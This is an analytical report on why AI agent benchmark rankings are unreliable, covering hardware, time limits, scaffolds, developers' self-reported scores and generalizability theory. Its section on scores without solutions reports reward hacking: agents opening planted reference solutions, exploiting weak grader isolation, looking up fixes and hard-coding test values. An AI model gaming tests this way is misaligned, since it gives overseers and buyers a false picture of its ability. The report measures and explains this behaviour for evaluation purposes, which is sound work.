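The 6-point difference is between two setups running the same model. Much of this effect cancels out if a tester runs every model on the same machines, though Anthropic found that its size varied among its own models and did not rigorously test other companies' models. If two developers each use their own machines, the effect doesn't cancel out, and a lead of a few points may come entirely from the hardware. Anthropic advises scepticism about any lead below 3 points until the setups are known to match.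 On SWE-bench, where tasks need less memory, five times the baseline memory raised scores by only 1.54 points.

These hardware effects can be as large as the run-to-run variation that Bjarnason and colleagues found, and averaging over more runs does not remove them.

The repairs in version 2.1 show more clearly how such problems affect the ranking. The Terminal-Bench (2026) release notes list eight tasks in which at least one valid solution could not finish reliably with the resources provided, and nine that broke because outside software changed. In other tasks, the instructions did not match the tests. Buchanan, Linderman and Re, in *Benchmarks as Software*, compared 19 agents before and after the repairs. Scores rose by up to 12 points, but the two rankings had a correlation of 0.958, so the faults had lowered scores without changing the order much.

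Time limits can have a larger effect. Buchanan and colleagues also moved an OpenAI model from Codex, OpenAI's coding product, to Terminus 2, the benchmark's standard scaffold. The model's accuracy fell by up to 29.9 points, but allowing more time per task closed the gap.

Version 4.0 allows eight hours for every task, and frontier models now rarely run out of time. The extra time may have changed the order near the top. On 3.0, GPT-5.6 Sol led Fable 5 34.4% to 33.8%. On 4.0, Fable 5 led 44.5% to 37.3%, according to *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch page for a later model. Fable 5 had used about twice as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) as Sol on 3.0, so tight time limits probably hurt it more. Version 4.0 also repaired 19 tasks and removed eight, so the extra time may explain only part of the reversal.

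### Scores without solutions

Entrants have sometimes changed the time limits. In 2025, OpenBlock submitted results for its agent OB-1 with altered limits. According to Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025), OpenBlock reran the agent under the correct limits and it still ranked first. The Terminal-Bench team later removed OB-1 from the leaderboard because the agent contained encrypted solutions, and OpenBlock apologised. The team also removed QuantFlow's agent Pilot, whose setup included the tests. QuantFlow said it had included them by accident.

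The team calls these cases cheating because the entrant altered the benchmark or gave the agent the answers. It treats reward hacking separately because the model finds the shortcut itself, most often a solution on the internet.

In April 2026, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, described an agent they had built to look for weaknesses in eight well-known agent benchmarks instead of doing the tasks. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that it scored 100%, or very nearly, on six of them, about 98% on GAIA, which tests general assistants, and 73% on OSWorld, which tests desktop computer use. The researchers blamed poor isolation between the agent and the software that grades it. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) cites the audit as part of the evidence that agents can exploit Terminal-Bench.

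The audit measured what an agent built to cheat can score, not how much of an ordinary model's score comes from cheating. Roth and colleagues came closer to measuring this by placing a folder with the reference solution and the tests in all 89 tasks of version 2.1 and recording whether the agent opened them. With no instruction about cheating, Kimi K3 opened the files in 23% of its runs, Claude Opus 5 in 31%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 34%, GLM-5.2 in 45% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 48%. A general instruction to avoid unintended solutions cut the rate by roughly half for four of the models, but Gemini's rose to 60%.

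These rates don't measure the share of each model's points that came from cheating. A note in the folder explained what the files were but didn't forbid reading them, and some agents may have opened them while looking around. In one run, Opus 5 told the user that it had read the solution and offered to redo the task without it. Still, agents opened the files more often on tasks that took longer to solve, which are probably the tasks that separate good models from very good ones.

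A model's cheating rate on one test is also a poor predictor of its rate on another. Roth and colleagues gave four of the models two other tests of reward hacking. All four cheated on 78% to 100% of the tasks in one test and on 2% or less in the other. Of the four, GLM-5.2 cheated most often on the Terminal-Bench tasks but least often on the test with the high rates. Nobody can therefore use a model's rate on one benchmark to correct its score on another.

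### How testers respond

Developers reply that they screen their models for this behaviour. OpenAI built an evaluation with difficult or impossible tasks to test whether a model would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. That is a large improvement on OpenAI's own test, but Roth and colleagues' results suggest that it may not carry over to other kinds of shortcut. NIST argues that evaluators must also make a benchmark's grading withstand reward hacking, because models may learn it during training.

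Since version 3.0, Terminal-Bench's software has copied only the agent's finished work into a separate container for grading. Version 4.1 adds protection for tasks in which the grader has to run the agent's code, and corrects tests that rejected valid solutions. The Terminal-Bench team also uses a language model to review every passing run on its leaderboard, and gives zero to any run in which the agent cheated.

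Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, applies the same rule. According to its *Coding Agent Index Methodology*, Claude Sonnet 5, running in Claude Code, reads the full record of each attempt that passed. It checks for interference with the grading, copied solutions and answers that the agent never worked out. An agent may install packages and read documentation, and it keeps its credit if it searched for the solution, found nothing and then did the work. The company's *Coding Agent Benchmarks* shows the share of each model's attempts that passed but lost credit for reward hacking, so readers can see how much the rule lowered each score. The judge can make mistakes, and it is an Anthropic model reviewing both Anthropic's models and their rivals.

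### When cheating changes the order

Let *p* be the share of tasks that a model passes without cheating, and *h* the extra share that it passes only because it cheats. For models A and B, with published scores *S*,

$$S_A-S_B=(p_A-p_B)+(h_A-h_B)$$

Cheating therefore reverses the order of two models only when it raises the worse model's score more than the better model's, by a margin larger than the better model's lead without cheating.

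Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, gives a real example. Jain works at Cursor, which develops the coding model Composer. Cursor ran models on SWE-bench Multilingual in a standard setup, then again in one without the project's later history and with internet access limited to package downloads. These are six of the eighteen results:

| Model and effort setting | Standard setup (%) | Restricted setup (%) | Loss (points) |
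|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.2 | 82.0 | 9.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (max) | 84.8 | 80.5 | 4.3 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2 | 71.6 | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | 79.0 | 75.2 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 77.8 | 74.4 | 3.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.3 | 76.1 | 0.3 |

Opus 4.8 lost the most but stayed first because it had started far ahead. Composer 2.5 lost less but fell from third of the six models to last, while Opus 4.6 rose from last to third. Some of the losses may come from blocking legitimate internet use, such as reading documentation. Cursor had no obvious reason to exaggerate the losses, since its own model, Composer 2.5, ended up last. However, Jain does recommend tests based on private code, such as Cursor's own benchmark.

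Scores also depend on how evaluators handle cheating. On SWE-bench Pro, Cursor's automated auditor found that Opus 4.8 had looked up the fix in 63% of the tasks it solved. Giving zero for those tasks would lower its score from 87.1% to about 32%. When Cursor blocked the lookups instead, Opus scored 73.0%, so it could evidently solve most of those tasks by itself. A zero is a reasonable penalty for breaking the rules, but it can greatly understate what a model can do. Snorkel AI (2026) now limits its Senior SWE-Bench leaderboard to the 88 tasks out of 100 on which no agent succeeded by reward hacking. This treats all models alike, but it could remove many of the hardest tasks.

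### OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra

Developers usually publish the first scores for a new model, and they choose the tests, the settings and which rival models to include. OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra has 40 rows of results for Astra, its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol, three Claude models and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Astra has a score in all 40 rows, Claude Fable 5.1 in 17 and Gemini 3.8 Flash in eight.

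Some of the gaps have good explanations. OpenAI left Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 out of three biology and chemistry tests because the models refused most of the questions. It doesn't explain why Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash are also missing from those rows. Several other rows are for internal OpenAI tests, which outsiders can't easily repeat.

OpenAI published some results that favoured its rivals. Astra scored 57.2% on the academic test Humanity's Last Exam and 61.2 on a composite index from Artificial Analysis, while Fable 5.1 scored 65.0% and 65.7.

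The footnotes also show differences in settings. On FrontierCode, which tests whether a project's maintainers would accept a code change, Astra received an extra instruction to follow the project's conventions and avoid unnecessary files. OpenAI says that the instruction resembles one in Codex and that the company did not tune it for the test. Astra scored 53.3% on the main set of tasks, about the same as Fable 5 (53.5%) and Opus 5 (53.4%). Astra might have scored clearly lower than both without the extra instruction.

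On ExploitGym, a test of computer security skills, OpenAI removed the six-hour limit for its own two models and says this made little difference because they work quickly. For Fable, it used scores from Mythos, a version with fewer safeguards, which probably helped Anthropic in the comparison.

The difference was greatest on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, where OpenAI reports 99.9% for Astra and 30.2% for Opus 5. OpenAI ran Astra in its own scaffold, which changed two settings, according to a footnote. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives 62.7% for Astra in the standard scaffold and 99.9% in one that keeps the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long conversations. OpenAI had already argued in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the official setup held its models back. OpenAI has a good case for testing a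 model with the settings that customers use, but a fair comparison would give rivals their best settings too. Astra's 62.7% is still more than twice the score listed for Opus 5, so the scaffold affects the size of Astra's lead more than the order of the two models.

Other scores came from different sources. The Claude scores on BenchCAD, a test of engineering design, reflect three changes to the test that Anthropic describes in its report on Fable 5.1. For OSWorld 2.0, OpenAI used Claude results that the benchmark's creators produced under the official settings. For Opus 5, Fable 5 and Sol on Terminal-Bench Science, it lists the same scores as the benchmark's maintainers, which is fairer than rerunning only its own model.

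Each result is the model's highest score at any effort setting. The highest of several noisy scores tends to be a little too high, and this error grows as a developer tries more settings.

### The same models in other hands

OpenAI and Anthropic have each published Terminal-Bench 2.1 results for both GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. In R&D World's (2026) comparison of their figures, each company had its own model ahead. On the Terminal-Bench leaderboard, the two models score almost the same when each runs in its developer's own scaffold, but Fable 5 leads when both run in Terminus 2.

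Even independent testers disagree about which of the newer pair, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, scores higher. Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* ranks Astra higher, while Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 2.1* ranks Fable 5.1 higher. On version 4.0, Artificial Analysis (2026) puts Astra 7 points ahead, but Snorkel AI lists almost equal scores, apparently for the same version.

| Version | Who ran or published it | OpenAI model (%) | Claude model (%) | OpenAI's lead (points) |
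|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | OpenAI | GPT-5.5: 88.0 | Fable 5: 83.4 | 4.6 |
| 2.1 | Anthropic | GPT-5.5: about 81 | Fable 5: 84.3 | about −3 |
| 2.1 | Terminal-Bench, developers' scaffolds | GPT-5.5: 83.4 | Fable 5: 83.1 | 0.3 |
| 2.1 | Terminal-Bench, Terminus 2 | GPT-5.5: 78.2 | Fable 5: 80.4 | −2.2 |
| 2.1 | Vals AI | Astra: 87.3 | Fable 5.1: 85.0 | 2.3 |
| 2.1 | Artificial Analysis | Astra: 89.9 | Fable 5.1: 91.4 | −1.5 |
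| 4.0 | OpenAI | Astra: 57.9 | Fable 5.1: 55.8 | 2.1 |
| 4.0 | Artificial Analysis | Astra: 59 | Fable 5.1: 52 | 7 |
| 4.0 | Snorkel AI | Astra: 58.2 | Fable 5.1: 57.9 | 0.3 |

OpenAI's lead in the first row comes almost entirely from its score for its own model. Its figure for Fable 5 is within half a point of the maintainers' result, and its figures for Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are identical to theirs. But its 88.0% for GPT-5.5 is 4.6 points higher than the maintainers' result with Codex. OpenAI apparently compared its own run of GPT-5.5 with rival scores from the public leaderboard. Better hardware or a different version of Codex could produce such a gap without any dishonesty.

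The independent runs also differ from one another. Vals AI ran every model in Terminus 2. Artificial Analysis got its best results from Astra at "high" effort and Fable 5.1 at "max". In the Fable run, if Fable refuses on safety grounds, another model, often a weaker one, takes over the attempt, and its work still counts towards Fable's score. Within Artificial Analysis's own tests, Astra scored 59% on version 4.0 in the general test and 56% in Codex.

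The Terminal-Bench maintainers are not completely independent of the developers. OpenAI, Anthropic, Z.ai and SpaceX AI help pay for the leaderboard runs, and the engineer who wrote Anthropic's article on hardware also ran the experiments that set the resource limits for version 4.0. But the maintainers publish their data, and having several rival funders makes it harder for any one of them to bias the results.

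Large score differences are much more reliable than small ones. GPT-6.2 Astra leads GPT-5.6 Sol on version 4.0 by 20.6 points in OpenAI's results and by 19 points in both of Artificial Analysis's tests, which is good evidence that Astra is the better agent for this kind of work. The evidence for ranking the top three models in Artificial Analysis's *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* is much weaker, because first and third place are about two tasks apart. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 67.2%, Gemini 4 Carbon 65.2% and Astra 64.1%.

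## The Holistic Agent Leaderboard: does a model keep its rank in another scaffold?

On Terminal-Bench, Claude Fable 5 either leads GPT-5.5 or roughly ties with it, depending on the scaffold, but one pair of models can't show how often this happens. Researchers at Princeton University run the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which has results for dozens of models on nine benchmarks, with two or three scaffolds for each benchmark. That is enough to estimate roughly how much a model's rank depends on its scaffold.

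### One test framework for nine benchmarks

Before *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), researchers often tested different models in different scaffolds, which made their results hard to compare. Kapoor and colleagues chose nine models and nine benchmarks, and found only two benchmarks on which anyone had tested at least four of those models in the same scaffold. They built a framework that can run any scaffold on any of the benchmarks. It runs each task in its own isolated environment, records every exchange with the model, adds up the cost and collects the grade.

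The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's first study consisted of 21,730 runs and cost about $40,000. The models included GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and the much cheaper Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the tasks covered coding, scientific research, web browsing and customer service. On CORE-Bench Hard, for example, the agent has to reproduce a published paper's results using the original code and data.

Most of the scaffolds were specialised for one benchmark, but Kapoor and colleagues also wrote a generalist scaffold that used the same tools and instructions for every task. The specialised scaffold beat the generalist one in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard and in 11 of 12 on a 50-task sample of SWE-bench Verified. The models could still rank in the same order with either type of scaffold.

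On Online-Mind2Web, where agents carry out tasks on live websites, the scaffold did affect the models' order. Of the two scaffolds, BrowserUse controls the browser through automation software and SeeAct works from screenshots. Claude models did better in BrowserUse and OpenAI's models did better in SeeAct, so testing with only one scaffold would have favoured one company. Running GPT-5 in SeeAct cost $171 and running Claude Sonnet 4 in BrowserUse cost $1,577, although their accuracy differed by only two percentage points.

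A shared framework doesn't make every comparison fair. "High" reasoning effort meant a budget of 4,096 tokens for the Claude models, but OpenAI doesn't publish what its settings mean. Together AI, which hosts other developers' models, replaced DeepSeek R1 with a newer version without changing the name customers use to request it. High costs also limited most evaluations to one run, so chance may explain some of the 21 comparisons, out of 36, in which more reasoning effort didn't improve accuracy.

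### What the logs revealed

Kapoor and colleagues also used GPT-5 to look for shortcuts, errors and technical obstacles in 1,634 logs, the full records of what the agents did. People checked samples of the flagged logs and agreed with 87% to 100% of the flags, depending on the benchmark. They did not check for problems that GPT-5 had missed.

Some agents got credit without doing the work. AssistantBench tasks require information that takes a long time to find on the web, but in eight cases agents found the benchmark's answers online. On two science benchmarks, some agents wrote plausible values directly into their programs to pass the tests.

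In roughly 40% of failed tasks on three benchmarks, the agent ran into at least one technical obstacle, such as a crashing browser or a missing software package. Nobody knows how many of those tasks the agents would have solved without the obstacles, because Kapoor and colleagues could not afford to fix each one and rerun the task from that point.

All failures also get the same score, though a buyer would care a great deal about the differences between them. An agent that gives up on a task gets a zero, and so does one that books a flight with the wrong credit card, which happened in some runs.

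The wording of the instructions hurt some models more than others. Under AssistantBench's instructions, agents must not guess, and Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes withheld a correct answer because it wasn't sure enough. Agents must also leave the answer blank when they can't find the information, but the scaffold's instructions required a written answer marked as unsuccessful. Some models therefore explained why they had no answer, and the grader treated the explanation as an answer.

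The most serious discovery concerned τ-bench, the test of customer-service agents. Its official "few-shot" scaffold shows the model worked examples before it starts. The logs showed that the examples file for the airline tasks contained tasks from the test itself. Kapoor and colleagues had spent about $1,000 on runs with this scaffold, and they discarded all the results.

### Signal and noise in a ranking

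By 2026 the leaderboard had grown to 54 models and 13 scaffolds. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Michael Hardy and colleagues used 29,923 of its runs to examine which conclusions the rankings support. They applied generalizability theory, a method from human testing that Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book.

A scaffold that lowers every model's score by the same amount doesn't change their ranking, but one that suits some models better than others can. Suppose model A scores 60% and model B 50% in one scaffold. If both lose 20 points in another scaffold, A is still ahead, but if A falls to 45% and B rises to 55%, the order reverses.

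Generalizability theory separates these effects by estimating how much each one contributes to the variance of the results. For one benchmark, the reliability of the model ranking is

$$\text{reliability}=\frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2+\dfrac{\sigma_{MT}^2}{n_T}+\dfrac{\sigma_{MS}^2}{n_S}+\dfrac{\sigma_e^2}{n_T\,n_S}}$$

where *n_T* is the number of tasks and *n_S* the number of scaffolds in which each model runs.

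The signal is σ²_M, the variance between models that persists across tasks and scaffolds. When the models are nearly equal, σ²_M is small, and even a careful test will often rank them in the wrong order.

The other three terms are noise that can change the order. σ²_MT measures how much the models' relative performance varies from task to task, and it is divided by the number of tasks because these differences average out over a long test. σ²_MS measures how much their relative performance varies between scaffolds, and only testing in more scaffolds reduces its effect. σ²_e covers everything else, including luck in a single run, and adding either tasks or scaffolds reduces its effect.

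The formula leaves out task difficulty and the general quality of a scaffold. If all the models face the same tasks in the same scaffolds, these factors raise or lower every model's score together, as the strict examiner does.

Reliability is 0 if the ranking is pure noise and 1 if it has no noise. It equals the squared correlation between the measured scores and the average scores the models would get over all suitable tasks and scaffolds. As the number of tasks grows, two of the noise terms approach zero, but σ²_MS/*n_S* remains. A benchmark with a million tasks and one scaffold would measure very precisely how well the models work in that scaffold.

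If the aim is to rank systems instead of models, the quality of the scaffold and its fit with the model count as signal, because they are part of the system. The only noise then comes from the choice of tasks and from luck.

### Reliable for systems, less so for models

Hardy and colleagues found that all nine benchmarks rank systems reliably, with reliability values from 0.935 to 0.994. The values for ranking models are lower, from 0.148 to 0.841.

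| Benchmark | Tasks | Reliability for systems | Reliability for models | For models, with unlimited tasks | Chance that two random models are in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard | 45 | 0.972 | 0.841 | 0.892 | 87% |
| SciCode | 65 | 0.975 | 0.811 | 0.840 | 86% |
| ScienceAgentBench | 102 | 0.987 | 0.628 | 0.683 | 79% |
| τ-bench Airline | 50 | 0.944 | 0.572 | 0.669 | 77% |
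| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 | 0.993 | 0.543 | 0.552 | 76% |
| USACO | 307 | 0.994 | 0.375 | 0.377 | 71% |
| GAIA | 165 | 0.990 | 0.318 | 0.325 | 69% |
| AssistantBench | 33 | 0.935 | 0.182 | 0.210 | 64% |
| Online-Mind2Web | 300 | 0.974 | 0.148 | 0.153 | 63% |

Adding tasks would help very little. An unlimited supply of similar tasks would raise the reliability for models by at most 0.097, the gain on τ-bench Airline. Online-Mind2Web has 300 tasks, more than six times as many as CORE-Bench Hard, but ranks models far less reliably.

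Inter-scaffold reliability estimates how strongly the models' scores in one scaffold would correlate with their scores in another on the same tasks. The estimates range from 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web (95% interval 0.004 to 0.577) to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard (0.631 to 0.947). The low value fits the earlier finding that Claude models did better in BrowserUse and OpenAI's models in SeeAct. The estimates are imprecise because there are so few scaffolds, but the two intervals do not overlap, so CORE-Bench Hard almost certainly preserves the order of the models better than Online-Mind2Web.

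SciCode's ranking appears highly reliable partly because Hardy and colleagues measured variance in log-odds. This scale suits pass-or-fail results but stretches the differences between very low scores. Every model scores below 10% on SciCode, so a gap between 2% and 5% counts as large. The ranking is less reliable when measured in ordinary percentages.

Reliable rankings also don't guarantee reliable scores. A scaffold that lowers every model's score by 20 points leaves the order unchanged but can push a model below a threshold that a company or regulator has set. Hardy and colleagues conclude that the HAL data contain too little signal to support absolute scores.

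### The chance of getting two models in the right order

A reliability of 0.44 or 0.75 is hard to interpret by itself. If abilities and noise both follow normal distributions, the measured gap between two randomly chosen models and their true gap have a correlation equal to the square root of the reliability *r*. The chance that both gaps point the same way is

$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{\arcsin\sqrt{r}}{\pi}$$

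This formula gives the last column of the table. At a reliability of 0.148, the ranking puts about 63% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% by chance. That rises to about 73% at a reliability of 0.44 and 83% at 0.75. For systems, the same formula gives 92% to 98%.

Neighbours on the list are less likely than this to be in the right order, because the average includes many easy pairs, and almost any test will put a very strong model above a very weak one. Suppose a leaderboard has 20 models with normally distributed scores. Two neighbours in the middle are then about an eighth of a standard deviation apart. Even with a reliability of 0.75, the higher of the two is really better only about 56% of the time, and with a reliability of 0.148, only 51%. In the real data, Hardy and colleagues find that the chance that two neighbouring models are in the right order is often close to one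 half.

### Nine benchmarks instead of one

Some models do better on some benchmarks than on others, which adds another source of noise when ranking models as agents in general. Hardy and colleagues therefore fitted all nine benchmarks together. They estimate that such a ranking has a reliability of about 0.44 when it is based on a single benchmark, and that spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks raises it to 0.75.

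Their variance estimates show where the gain comes from. The variance between models is 0.61. The part that depends on the benchmark is 0.27, the part that depends on the scaffold is 0.13, and the part that depends on the particular combination of benchmark and scaffold is 0.30. With *n_B* benchmarks, *n_S* scaffolds and so many tasks that the remaining noise is negligible,

$$\text{reliability}\approx\frac{0.61}{0.61+\dfrac{0.27}{n_B}+\dfrac{0.13}{n_S}+\dfrac{0.30}{n_B\,n_S}}$$

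With one scaffold, this gives 0.47 for one benchmark and 0.76 for nine, close to the published figures. Running every model in three scaffolds on all nine benchmarks would raise the result to about 0.88, though this figure is rough because the 95% interval for the scaffold variance runs from almost zero to 0.37. The estimates also suggest that how well a model works with a scaffold depends heavily on the kind of task, since 0.30 is more than twice 0.13. A model that works well with a scaffold on web tasks may have no such advantage on coding tasks.

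This result is a good argument for combining many benchmarks, as composite indices do. The choice of the nine benchmarks also matters. Removing CORE-Bench Hard reduces the reliability of the combined ranking more than removing any other, because that benchmark separates the models so clearly.

The full set of runs cost more than $47,000, but running about 14 tasks from each benchmark would cost $8,144 and still give a reliability of 0.71. When Hardy and colleagues drew 15 tasks per benchmark at random, 500 times, the top model matched that of the full ranking in 83% of the draws. Models still moved by four places on average, so a test this small shows only their approximate order.

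Hardy and colleagues checked the combined estimates by comparing two overall rankings with results from four outside benchmarks. One ranked models by average HAL score, and the other by estimated ability after removing the effects of tasks, benchmarks and scaffolds. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs of models that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau averaged 0.463 for the ranking by average score and 0.789 for the adjusted ranking. If there are no ties, the two rankings agreed with the outside benchmarks on an average of 73% and 89% of pairs, respectively.

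The direction was the same on all four outside benchmarks, but the evidence is weak. Three of the comparisons involve only six or seven models, and the interval for the difference includes zero on all four. Combining all 52 observations gives a smaller gap, 0.430 against 0.632. The simple average is also a weak baseline, because only nine of the 54 models ran on every benchmark and the others' averages come from different sets of tests. One of the outside benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified, has many faulty tasks, so agreement with it is limited evidence of validity.

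### Few scaffolds and missing combinations

The main weakness of the HAL data is that each benchmark has only two or three scaffolds, and most of the 13 scaffolds appear on only one benchmark. That makes it hard to tell whether a scaffold is good in general or merely suits the benchmark its designers wrote it for. On USACO, a set of competitive programming problems, only one of the 13 models ran in both scaffolds, so the reliability of 0.375 for that benchmark is little more than a guess.

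Each benchmark usually has one generalist scaffold and at least one specialised scaffold. These may differ more than two leading commercial products do, so the data may exaggerate the effect of switching between such products. The τ-bench Airline data have another problem, because Hardy and colleagues still list the few-shot scaffold that Kapoor's team discarded for leaking test tasks.

The models in HAL's first study are also more than a year old. Epoch AI finds that the scaffold matters most for weaker models, and *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) cites the same result from another study. Newer models may therefore depend less on their scaffold. But if they are also closer together in ability, smaller scaffold effects could still make their ranking just as unreliable as before.

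A better experiment would run every model in every scaffold. *Finding the Right Fit* does this with five models and four scaffolds on three benchmarks. *MedicalHarness* (2026) tries to separate the effects of the model, the scaffold, the fit between them and run-to-run variation on medical tasks. HAL can't fully separate run-to-run variation from the other effects, because it rarely runs the same model on the same task in the same scaffold more than once.

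### Smaller experiments with scaffolds

Epoch AI reports that switching the scaffold can change a model's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 15 points. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that GPT-5 scores 33.9% on the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard in Mini-SWE-Agent, a minimal scaffold, and 49.6% in OpenAI's own Codex.

These are changes in one model's score. They show that comparing two models in different scaffolds is unreliable, but not that the order would change if both moved to the same new scaffold. In the formula, the 15 points could come mostly from the scaffold's general quality, which cancels out when models are ranked in the same scaffold.

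Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*. They ran three models in all four of τ-bench's own scaffolds, on the same 15 retail customer-service tasks. "React" prompts the model to write out its reasoning before each action, and "act" leaves this step out. The table shows how many of the 15 tasks each model passed.

| Scaffold | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o |
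|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-calling | 11 | 10 | 10 |
| Few-shot | 11 | 8 | 9 |
| Act | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| React | 8 | 7 | 6 |

GPT-4o solved four fewer tasks with the react scaffold than with the tool-calling scaffold, a drop of 27 percentage points. It tied for first place with the act scaffold but came last with react. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a leaderboard that uses only one scaffold can favor one model over another.

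The numbers are too small to prove that the models' order depends on the scaffold. When the researchers reran Sonnet in the tool-calling scaffold without changing anything, it passed 13 tasks instead of 11. GPT-4o and Haiku are never more than one task apart, so chance could explain every change in their order. Much of the scaffold effect in this table also doesn't change the order. React was the worst scaffold for all three models, and no other model ever beat Sonnet. Zhang and colleagues present the results as estimates and report that none of their tests for a scaffold effect was statistically significant.

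They also found that the choice of scaffold explained more of the variance in these results than the choice of model. On other tasks, however, an analysis that *Finding the Right Fit* cites found a larger spread across models than across scaffolds. In HAL's pooled data, neither effect is clearly larger. Such comparisons depend on which models and scaffolds the researchers include. Three models of similar strength will differ little, and one poor scaffold can make the scaffold effect look large.

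### When the scaffold does the work

Zhang and colleagues also give an example of how a scaffold can hide differences between models. In their own benchmark, ComtradeBench, an agent has to collect trade records from a deliberately unreliable data service. It must retry failed requests, go through all the pages, remove duplicates and summary rows, and submit the cleaned records.

In the original version, the scaffold did all of this automatically. Claude and Kimi both scored 97.5, and a simple script with no language model scored 96.8. The researchers then had the model make these decisions and graded the submitted records against the correct ones. Scores ranged from 0.974 out of 1 for Claude Fable 5 to zero for the open-weight models Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 7B.

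Those two models handled the unreliable service better than their scores of zero suggest. Llama, for example, could fetch most of the records but submitted an empty file. A scaffold that writes the file automatically would help Llama a lot and Fable 5 hardly at all, and σ²_MS measures this kind of difference in fit.

Zhang and colleagues therefore propose that a benchmark can support a claim about the model only if the model makes the decisions the benchmark is meant to test. If the scaffold makes some of those decisions, they say the evaluator should either let the model make them or describe the score as a result for the whole system.

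### Success that does not repeat

HAL's single runs also don't show whether an agent would succeed again. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), from the Princeton group behind HAL, divides an agent's consistency into three parts. Outcome consistency is whether repeated attempts at the same task give the same result. Trajectory consistency is whether the agent takes similar steps each time, and resource consistency is whether it uses similar amounts of computing and money.

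*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) illustrates how low outcome consistency can be. An agent using GPT-5 attempted each of a set of computer tasks ten times. It solved about 78% of the tasks at least once, but only about 36% every time. The remaining tasks it solved, about 42% of the total, succeeded in some attempts and failed in others, so the result of a single attempt at one of them would depend on chance.

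Princeton University's *Key Findings* describes the same pattern across many models. Over 24 months, accuracy rose steadily while consistency stayed low. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action on each attempt but in a different order. Some models were much more sensitive than others to harmless rewording of the instructions.

This matters for rankings because the most accurate model may not be the most consistent. Princeton University finds that smaller models are often as consistent as larger ones or more so, perhaps because larger models can approach a task in more ways. On ComtradeBench, GPT-5 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 had nearly equal average scores, 0.930 and 0.924, but GPT-5's worst run scored zero, while Haiku's worst scored 0.787. Haiku could therefore be the better choice for an agent that issues refunds without supervision.

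### Ranking systems for buyers

A company that pays for Claude Code or Codex gets a model and a scaffold together, and benefits if the two fit well. *Harness-Bench* (2026) reports that another study, AgencyBench, found that commercial models do best in their own developers' software. For such a customer, averaging over scaffolds discards useful information, and only the reliabilities above 0.93 matter.

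This is a good objection, and Hardy and colleagues accept it for anyone choosing between finished systems. But the high reliability values only describe how well the ranking would hold up on new tasks from the same benchmark, and a system that does well on airline bookings may not do well on spreadsheets. The values are also high partly because the lists mix good and bad scaffolds. A model in a strong scaffold is easy to rank above the same model in a weak one, and every such pair raises the reliability. Two strong systems at the top of the list can still be too close to separate.

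A system ranking also applies only to the systems in it. If a developer updates its coding product, the old result may no longer hold, even if the model is the same. Many companies connect models to software they wrote themselves, which no leaderboard has tested. They need to know how a model will perform in a scaffold it has not been tested in, so the lower reliabilities are the relevant ones for them. If two models are close on the leaderboard, such a company would learn more by running both in its own software on a sample of its own tasks.

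## The Epoch and Artificial Analysis indices: many benchmarks in one number

Pooling nine benchmarks gave the Holistic Agent Leaderboard a much more reliable ranking of models than a single benchmark could. A composite index goes further by combining a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and Artificial Analysis publishes an Intelligence Index and a Coding Agent Index.

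In September 2026, Epoch ranked GPT-6 Astra above Claude Fable 5.1, and Artificial Analysis ranked the two new models the other way round. The two indices use different tests and combine them differently, so each ranking could be correct for its own mix of tests.

### How Epoch compares models that took different tests

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind the ECI. They had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so about four-fifths of the possible scores were missing. Averaging whatever scores a model has would reward models that took only easy tests. The researchers adapted item response theory, a method that schools use to compare students who sat different exams. Three numbers determine the score *s* that a model should get on a benchmark:

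$$s=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(C-D)}}$$

Each model has a capability *C*, and each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it.

The slope determines how sharply scores rise around that point. In an example from Epoch AI's *Methodology*, WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. As a model's capability rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models near 145, but much stronger models all score close to 100% on it and much weaker ones close to zero.

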